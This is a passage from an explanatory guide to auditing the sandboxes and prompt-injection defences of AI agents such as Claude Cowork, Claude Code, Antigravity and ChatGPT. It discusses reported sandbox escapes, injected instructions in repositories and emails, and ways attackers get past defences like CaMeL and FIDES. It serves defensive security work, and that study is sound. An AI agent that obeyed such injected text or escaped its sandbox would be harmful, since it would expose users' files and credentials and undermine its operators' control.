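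This argument is strong because someone in that position can usually read the user's files without Cowork, and Armadin's route led from the host into the virtual machine, not out of it. The attacker mainly gains a place to hide, because security software on the host cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine, as Anthropic acknowledges. The argument could be weaker on a PC that several people share, because the service relied on each program to stay within its own session.

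Google downgraded the Antigravity findings on the grounds that they were difficult to exploit. Cohen and colleagues quote Google as saying that exploiting one of them would require social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing an injected instruction. They reply that coding agents routinely read text from strangers, such as READMEs, bug reports and package documentation. A developer can have good reason to trust a repository that contains one hostile comment.

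Their reply is particularly strong for the second finding, which describes a way to bypass Antigravity's Secure Mode. Users presumably turn on the strictest setting because they expect some content to be hostile. A flaw that is hard to exploit can fairly be rated less severe, but that doesn't justify leaving it open, as Google apparently had when The Next Web reported on the findings.

Vendors can also say that the user approved the action. Anthropic's fixes to Claude Code suggest that this defence doesn't cover actions taken before the user answers. Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's files before the user had said whether they trusted the folder, and it fixed the problem by delaying that step until after the answer. Approval also means little if the user can't judge the request. Anthropic says that Cowork's users, who often aren't programmers, shouldn't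 have to evaluate shell commands, so the product needs a boundary that is always on.

For that reason, Anthropic's decision on SharedRoot is harder to accept. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026) reports Anthropic's reasoning that the flaw was in Linux, not in Cowork, and that installing the Linux fix would resolve it. This reasoning is correct but incomplete.

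Anthropic had written that Cowork's original design mounted the user's chosen folder and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". It had also said that two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms would still work if an attacker gained root in the virtual machine. SharedRoot showed that, on a local installation, the stated limit on folders held only if the kernel had no exploitable flaw.

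### Whether the flaw was fixed

Published reports can disagree about what a vendor changed. Techzine described the Docker flaw as affecting Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, then reported that it had been resolved. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) settles the conflict because it gives each vendor's answer separately and shows that only Cursor shipped a fix.

TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* describes SharedRoot as "partially mitigated", which is more accurate than The Hacker News's "patched" because the new default doesn't protect people who still run Cowork locally.

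To check their exposure, these users would have to find out which kernel runs inside the virtual machine and whether it includes the fix. They can't go by Cowork's version number. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) points out that the researchers named no affected versions and that the attack has no CVE number of its own. On 21 July, Ubuntu still listed several of its kernel branches as vulnerable or awaiting a fix.

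AgentCore has the opposite problem, because old reports describe a route as open that has since been closed. In March 2026, The Hacker News reported that Amazon had decided the lookups were intended. BeyondTrust added a note about the April repair to the top of its page, but the text below still says that Amazon decided not to fix the issue.

When accounts conflict, a new test is best if the auditor can run one. Otherwise, an advisory for the specific product is the best place to start, followed by the researcher's detailed account.

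### Five questions for a finding

An auditor can judge a finding by answering these questions in order:

1. *What limit did the vendor promise?* Check the documentation, the names of settings and the approval windows as they were when the customer started using the product. A promise can be implicit, as with a delete button.
2. *Who crosses the limit?* It could be the user, the model acting unprompted, or an outsider whose text the model reads. If an attacker must already control the host, there may be no limit left to cross.
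3. *Whose data or authority do they reach?* Reading your own file is different from reading someone else's, or from sending mail as them.
4. *How much does the user have to do?* Opening a document is ordinary use. Pasting in a stranger's prompt requires more of the user, and turning off a protection requires more still.
5. *Does another constraint enforced in code still stop the harm?* A model that usually refuses doesn't count.

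A gap is a vulnerability if it either breaks a promised limit or gives someone data or authority they aren't entitled to, and no other constraint in code prevents the harm. A gap that lets a stranger read a user's files can therefore be a vulnerability even if the vendor never promised to prevent it. If another constraint does prevent the harm, the gap is a weakness, and the auditor should record which constraint prevents the harm.

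The fourth answer affects how severe the gap is, but not whether it is a vulnerability. Severity is partly a matter of judgement, even for a well-understood flaw. SOCRadar reports that the Linux kernel's maintainers scored the flaw behind SharedRoot at 7.8, while Ubuntu and Red Hat scored it at 6.7, because they made different assumptions about what an attacker needs first.

By this procedure, the AgentCore lookups were a vulnerability for customers who had relied on the original wording. Both Antigravity findings are vulnerabilities, possibly of lower severity. Armadin's finding is a weakness unless it lets one user of a shared PC reach another user's session. SharedRoot is a vulnerability on a Mac whose virtual machine has the unpatched kernel. If the kernel is patched, SharedRoot is a weakness, but another kernel flaw could make it a vulnerability again.

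### Three cases in ChatGPT

The table applies the questions to ChatGPT as the researchers found it, before OpenAI changed how containers were shared.

| Question | User lists files in their own sandbox | Deleted chat's file is visible to its owner | Third-party GPT reads that file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised limit | None against running code there | Deletion, if OpenAI said it covered files | Private files stay private from a GPT's builder |
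| Who crosses it | The user | The owner, in a later chat | The builder, through the GPT's instructions |
| Data or authority reached | The user's files and the container's system files | The owner's own file | Another person's file |
| User action | Asks for a list | Deletes the chat, then opens another | Opens the GPT |
| Other constraint in code | The container's boundary | None found | None against reading or changing the file |
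| Verdict | Not a vulnerability | Vulnerability if OpenAI promised to delete the file; usually low severity | Vulnerability, high severity |

Marco Figueroa, who manages bug-bounty programmes for AI at Mozilla, encountered the first case by accident when ChatGPT answered a programming request with an error about a missing directory. Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files* reports that he could then list, upload, move and run files in the sandbox. OpenAI told the publication that it did not consider this a vulnerability. Figueroa called it a "pure design flaw" and warned that the information could help someone escape the sandbox.

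He may be right that it would help, but such a person would still need a flaw in the container's boundary, and that flaw would be the vulnerability. The verdict would also change if the list revealed another user's files or a key that worked outside the sandbox.

A GPT's knowledge files should be considered separately because they belong to its builder. OpenAI's interface warned builders that users could download these files when Code Interpreter was on, so a download didn't break any promise to builders who had seen the warning. Figueroa says people put confidential information from their organisations into GPTs, thinking it wasn't available to everyone. This misunderstanding is a good reason to make the warning clearer.

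The deleted file is harder to judge. Its owner is entitled to read it, and nobody else gains access if the later chat contains only the owner's words. But the owner deleted the chat and may reasonably have expected the file to be deleted too. The finding is more serious if the model also reads a stranger's web page in the later chat.

OpenAI accepted the third case as a security problem. An approval window for outgoing data would not have changed the verdict, because the GPT could also alter the file.

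### When a vendor fixes a flaw silently

The provider of a hosted service can repair it for every customer at once, and customers often have nothing to install, so a public advisory may seem unnecessary. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that AgentCore's users cannot patch the managed environment themselves.

But customers also need to know what was exposed before the repair, and when, to decide which keys to replace, which logs to search, and whether they have to notify anyone whose data may have leaked. A CVE number gives customers, auditors and security tools a common name for the flaw, and other vendors can use the CVE record to check their own products for the same mistake.

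A silent fix to installed software can also leave people exposed, because they don't know the update is urgent. Anthropic quietly patched Claude Code's network filter 50 days before the flaw became widely known on 20 May 2026, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape*. Some of the affected agents ran in GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs, where they may have had access to cloud credentials.

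Vendors have a good reason to delay publishing the details of a vulnerability, since attackers can use them before customers have updated. This doesn't justify withholding the details permanently, and the delay protects customers less when the fix is public. Anthropic's corrected code was public throughout those 50 days, so an attacker who followed the changes could have noticed the flaw before most customers heard of it.

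After a repair, customers can ask the provider:

- when the exposure began and ended, and which versions or modes it affected
- whether the provider searched its logs for signs of misuse, and how far back those logs go
- whether the repair closed the route or only changed a default
- which CVE number or other public identifier refers to the flaw
- whether the provider changed its description of a security limit, and what the earlier wording was

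Cohen and colleagues suggest that prospective buyers ask which commands skip approval, whether the product can distinguish files the user made from files the agent made, and what it records when a trusted program runs something the agent wrote. Administrators of Cowork, for example, can export its event logs afterwards, but Anthropic says this isn't the same as live monitoring.

When Willison linked to Anthropic's account of Cowork's design, he complained that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough for him to know how far to trust them. Customers can test some of the limits themselves, but they can't learn from a test today what was exposed last year.

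## Closing the gaps and what it costs

The audit of the document assistant found a mailbox credential in the sandbox's settings, although no feature needed it there. The developers could tell the model not to use it, ask the user before each use, check every request made with it, swap it for one that can only read mail, or delete it. Deleting it is the best choice because no feature would break and no credential would be left to misuse. Most flows exist for a reason, though, so closing a gap usually removes some function, slows the system or takes up people's attention.

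### Five remedies, from strongest to weakest

| Remedy | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the flow away | Nothing by that route | Any feature that needed the flow stops working |
| Narrow the flow | Misuse of whatever remains | Some function, and work to find out what the product really needs |
| Enforce a rule in code at the interface | Anything the rule permits, and mistakes in the rule | Development, upkeep and a little speed |
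| Ask the user | Anything the user approves | Attention |
| Rely on the model | Anything that text can lead the model to do | Little to set up, but some failures are certain |

Developers can start with the strongest remedy and move to a weaker one only when the product needs something the stronger one would remove. They can also combine remedies. An assistant that edits documents has to write to the user's folder but may not have to delete anything there. Claude Cowork has a setting that lets the agent read and write but not delete.

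Rules in code slow an agent only slightly. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's file and network operations outside the model. It added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each permitted network request. When its rules did not resolve a case, the system called a model, which raised token use by 17.7 percent on ordinary runs.

Relying on a model is useful where nobody can write the rule down. For example, Claude Code's auto mode has a model judge commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic, it blocks only about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and stops about 83 percent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Because roughly one in six of those unwanted actions still runs, Anthropic recommends auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox.

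### Anthropic's three containment designs

In its May 2026 account, Anthropic argues that the boundary around an agent should depend on how well its users can judge what the agent is about to do. Its three products have different users and different boundaries.

On claude.ai, code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container that lasts for one session. The container uses gVisor, which sits between the code and the host's kernel. Users don't have to approve anything because the code can't reach their computers. This setup also leaves Claude without a lasting workspace or access to the user's own folders. An escape would mainly endanger Anthropic and its other customers, so the company devoted most of its preparation to conventional work such as network configuration and authentication between services.

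Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, where it needs the project files, the command line and sometimes the network. Most of its users can read a shell command, so Anthropic first relied on them to approve Claude's actions. Claude could read files freely but had to ask before writing, running a command or using the network. Anthropic later added operating-system restrictions, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Under these restrictions, Claude can read files and write within the project without asking, and network access is off by default.

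Reading stays open, though, so a credentials file may still be within Claude's reach unless the user or an administrator blocks its folder.

Cowork is for office workers, who often can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic put the work in a virtual machine instead of relying on users to approve commands. At first the whole agent ran there, and no program outside could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine so that Claude could still answer and help diagnose the fault.

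The code Claude writes still runs in the virtual machine, so Anthropic says moving the loop outside had little effect on security. But the loop's own file access now depends on checks in the desktop application. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some need to communicate with other programs on the computer. Administrators decide which of these servers to allow.

Anthropic lists several risks it missed: project settings that ran before the user had trusted the folder, a hostile prompt the user pasted in, the upload to a stranger's account through an approved domain, and a virtual machine that security software couldn't inspect. The upload got past a proxy that Anthropic had written itself. A drawback of enforcing rules in code is that each new proxy or path check is more custom software to test.

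### Approval fatigue

Within weeks of Claude Code's launch, Anthropic noticed that users were paying less attention to approval requests as they saw more of them. It cites the 93 percent approval rate as evidence, but we can't tell from that rate how many approvals were mistakes. A better test would be to plant harmless copies of dangerous requests and count how many users approve them, but Anthropic doesn't report doing this.

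In its data, experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. This suggests that they had moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. Such supervision can work when a mistake is reversible. It is much less useful for an upload, which may finish before anyone notices, or when several agents are working at once.

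The operating-system sandbox reduced approval requests by 84 percent, and the requests that remained would be more likely to need a developer's thought. Rules in code can therefore make the remaining requests more effective, as well as block some actions outright.

### A new environment for every session

To keep one session's files out of another, the harness can follow these steps:

1. Start a new sandbox from a clean image, with no files from earlier users or sessions.
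2. Copy in only the files that the user chose for this session.
3. Issue credentials that work only for this session.
4. At the end, save the results the user wants to keep, revoke the credentials and destroy the sandbox with its disk.

Users have to wait for the sandbox to start and may have to reinstall packages. A provider can shorten the wait by preparing sandboxes in advance, as long as it never gives one session a sandbox that another has used. Work that runs for several days has to store its state outside the sandbox.

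Destroying the sandbox does not remove injected instructions saved outside it. Anthropic warns that such an instruction can survive in product memory, project instruction files, shared folders or the saved state of a scheduled agent, and that the agent will load it again at the next start. Each kind of storage needs its own rule about who can write to it and which sessions can read it.

### Keys and accounts at the proxy

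Code in a sandbox often has to use a service that requires a key. A proxy outside the sandbox can hold the key, while the code receives only a temporary token. When the code sends a request, the proxy checks that the token belongs to this session and that the rules permit the destination and the operation. It then adds the real key and forwards the request. Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a limited token. An administrator can revoke this token without affecting the user's login.

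A stolen token would give a thief much less access than the real key. But hostile code doesn't have to steal the key if the proxy will use it for the code. If the proxy allows any email to any recipient, the code can still send out the user's documents. So the proxy's list of permitted operations matters as much as where the key is kept.

A proxy can also check which account will receive data. Anthropic added such a proxy to Cowork after the upload to a stranger's account. This proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch a web address.

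Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's software. Code with administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to bypass the proxy. The proxy also has to decrypt traffic to read the token, so a flaw in it could expose everything that passes through it.

### File handles and denial by default

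The harness can give the model a handle to a user's file instead of a path. When the user picks a document, the harness opens it and records it in a table for that session under a number, such as "file 3". To read or attach the document, the model passes that number, and the harness uses the file it has already opened. The harness opens nothing if the model passes a path or a number that isn't in the table.

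This is a simple form of the capability that Hardy recommended. The harness must look up each number in the current session's table, because otherwise the model could reach another user's file by guessing a number.

Handles are less convenient than paths. The model can't browse for a document that the user forgot to pick, and a search tool that added files to the table would need its own permission check. Programs in the sandbox usually expect paths, so the harness would have to copy the chosen files into the sandbox. If the user picks two files, the model can still attach the wrong one.

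A handle table denies access by default because it contains only what someone has granted. The same principle applies to network destinations, commands and shared folders. Some legitimate requests will fail until someone permits them, and the people who need them will complain. Nobody complains when an item is missing from a list of forbidden ones, so the gap can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

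### Planning before reading: CaMeL

None of these rules detects whether a stranger's text influenced a permitted action. In 2023, Willison proposed a partial solution called the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside content. A quarantined model reads that content but can't call tools. It stores its answers in named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading them.

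Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's, even though it can't change which tools the privileged model calls. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, addresses this flaw (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). The privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. DeepMind calls these records capabilities, but they are labels on data, whereas Hardy uses the word for references that grant access. When the program passes Bob's supposed address to the mail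 tool, the records show that it came from the notes. A policy can then require the user's approval unless the address belongs to a known contact.

Reported task completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites 67 percent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. That figure may come from an early version of the CaMeL paper. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but with no attack CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that its system completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies on. Both comparisons come from designers of rival systems, and the adapter may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks. They still suggest that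 a team shouldn't expect its own installation to complete 67 percent of tasks.

One reason for the losses is that the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any results, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a result and adapt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that tool descriptions had to state the exact format of each tool's results. CaMeL also uses more tokens. For the median task, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

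CaMeL trusts the user's message, so it wouldn't recognise a hostile prompt that the user had pasted in. Information can also leak through side channels. In an example from Tallam and Miller, a secret number determines how many times a program requests a web page, and the page's owner learns the number by counting the requests. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and if these prompt the user too often, approval fatigue returns.

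A fixed plan has another weakness when the agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote branches in advance for situations such as a cookie notice appearing, and a second model identified the situation from the screen. An advertisement that imitated a cookie notice could cause the second model to misidentify the situation and lead the agent to the attacker's site, even though every step was in the approved plan. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, and attacks got past both.

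Given five attempts at each of 109 tasks, their system retained up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance. Its success rate on the first attempt was 28 percent, and it used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

### Labels that follow the data: FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner work one step at a time, so it can respond to some of what it finds. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, a summary of both is open only to the people on both lists:

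{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. One rule permits a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. Another permits sending data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

If the planner read a stranger's email, everything it did next would count as untrusted, and the first rule would stop most useful work. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, as the Dual LLM pattern does. The planner can either open a variable, which triggers the restrictions, or send a quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers, such as whether any of three emails requests a meeting. A hostile email could cause a false "yes", but a yes-or-no answer can't carry instructions to the planner.

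Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
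| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completes many of the tasks that the basic agent fails once the checks are added, except in travel, where many tools are allowed to act on untrusted data anyway. Some of the remaining failures are unavoidable, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. A stronger model reduced the other failures, raising completion in travel from 41 to 68 percent.

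Costa and colleagues say the extra questions add delay and use more tokens, but they don't give an overall figure. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to computer use, it needed 29.6 times the tokens of an undefended agent because the planner reread the full history at every step. This figure describes their adaptation, not the original FIDES.

FIDES can't prevent an email from corrupting its own summary, for instance by telling the quarantined model to return a blank one. An observer may also learn something from which tools the agent calls, or when. The labels also have to be right, because if a developer marks a shared folder as trusted, the policy will accept instructions from anyone who can write there.

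Prudentia, a successor to FIDES, tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid policy violations. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted the approvals a person would have to give. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals over the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 percent compared with 75.7 percent.

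Prudentia avoids some of these approvals by asking the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user answers one question instead of ten. But if the list also contains a malicious eleventh item and the user overlooks it, they have approved that too. The single question works only if the user sees the whole text and has time to read it.

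Restrictive labels also tend to spread. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of agents in which any agent that received sensitive data stayed restricted afterwards. Direct links between agents reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents, but no arrangement prevented it. The simulation used no language model, so it can't predict how many real tasks would fail. It does suggest that a team will need a controlled way to remove labels, and the rule for removing them could also contain mistakes.

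### A separate model for each app: IsolateGPT

CaMeL and FIDES control what a piece of data may influence. IsolateGPT, formerly SecGPT, isolates third-party apps from each other. In an ordinary assistant, the descriptions and results of all installed apps go into one model's prompt. If a user compares fares from two ride services, one app's description could include an instruction to add a few dollars to the other's price.

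*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app its own model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request and sends it to the right app. If two apps need to cooperate, they exchange requests in a fixed format through the hub, with the user's permission. The ride service can then no longer write into the prompt that contains its rival's fare.

In the IsolateGPT paper's tests, the system could do everything that a version without isolation could. Isolation added less than 30 percent to the running time for 75.73 percent of queries, and 30 percent or more for the rest. Each permission request also takes some of the user's attention.

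Isolation can't protect an app from hostile text in its own data, such as an email that the mail app opens. The hub is also exposed, because its models read the apps' descriptions and results. *ACE* (2025) describes three attacks on the hub, which manipulate the planner, take over the component that carries out the plan, or disrupt the order of the plan's steps. ACE's design makes an abstract plan and checks it before any app runs. For the document assistant, which has one developer and no third-party apps, IsolateGPT would add delay without closing any of the gaps in the inventory.

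### Closing three gaps in the document assistant

Deleting the mailbox credential leaves three empty cells in the inventory. Each repair needs tests showing that it blocks an attempt that used to succeed and doesn't break an ordinary use.

| Flow | Repair | What users lose | Must now fail | Must still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File store → sandbox: mounted files | A new sandbox for each session, with copies of only the files the user picks | Old uploads no longer appear by themselves | A script in a second session looks for a marker file from the first | The script finds the marker in the first session, and in the second once the user picks the file |
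| Sandbox → package mirror: requests | A separate read-only credential for each session | Nothing, since no feature needs code to write notes on packages | A script tries to write a note on a test package | The script can install the package, and an administrator can write the same note |
| File store → mail connector: attachments | Handles for files the user picked, and a check of each file's owner against the login | The model can't attach a document the user hasn't picked | A stub in place of the model asks for a second test account's file, by path and by handle | The connector attaches the user's own file to a message to the auditor |

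The auditor should first run, on the old version, the attempts that the fix is meant to block. Each should succeed, which confirms that the test can detect the gap. For the package mirror, the developers must also revoke the old shared credential, since a copy may survive in a running sandbox or a saved image. The auditor can confirm the revocation by trying to write a note with the old credential.

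The attachment repair prevents the assistant from sending another customer's document, but a stranger's email could still cause the model to send one that the user picked. In the inventory, only the model's instructions require approval for outgoing mail. The developers could add an approval button whose signal goes straight to the harness, or a FIDES-style rule that requires the user's approval only when untrusted text has influenced the message. To test the button, the auditor has the stub request a message to the auditor's own address and leaves the button unpressed. No message should arrive until someone presses it.
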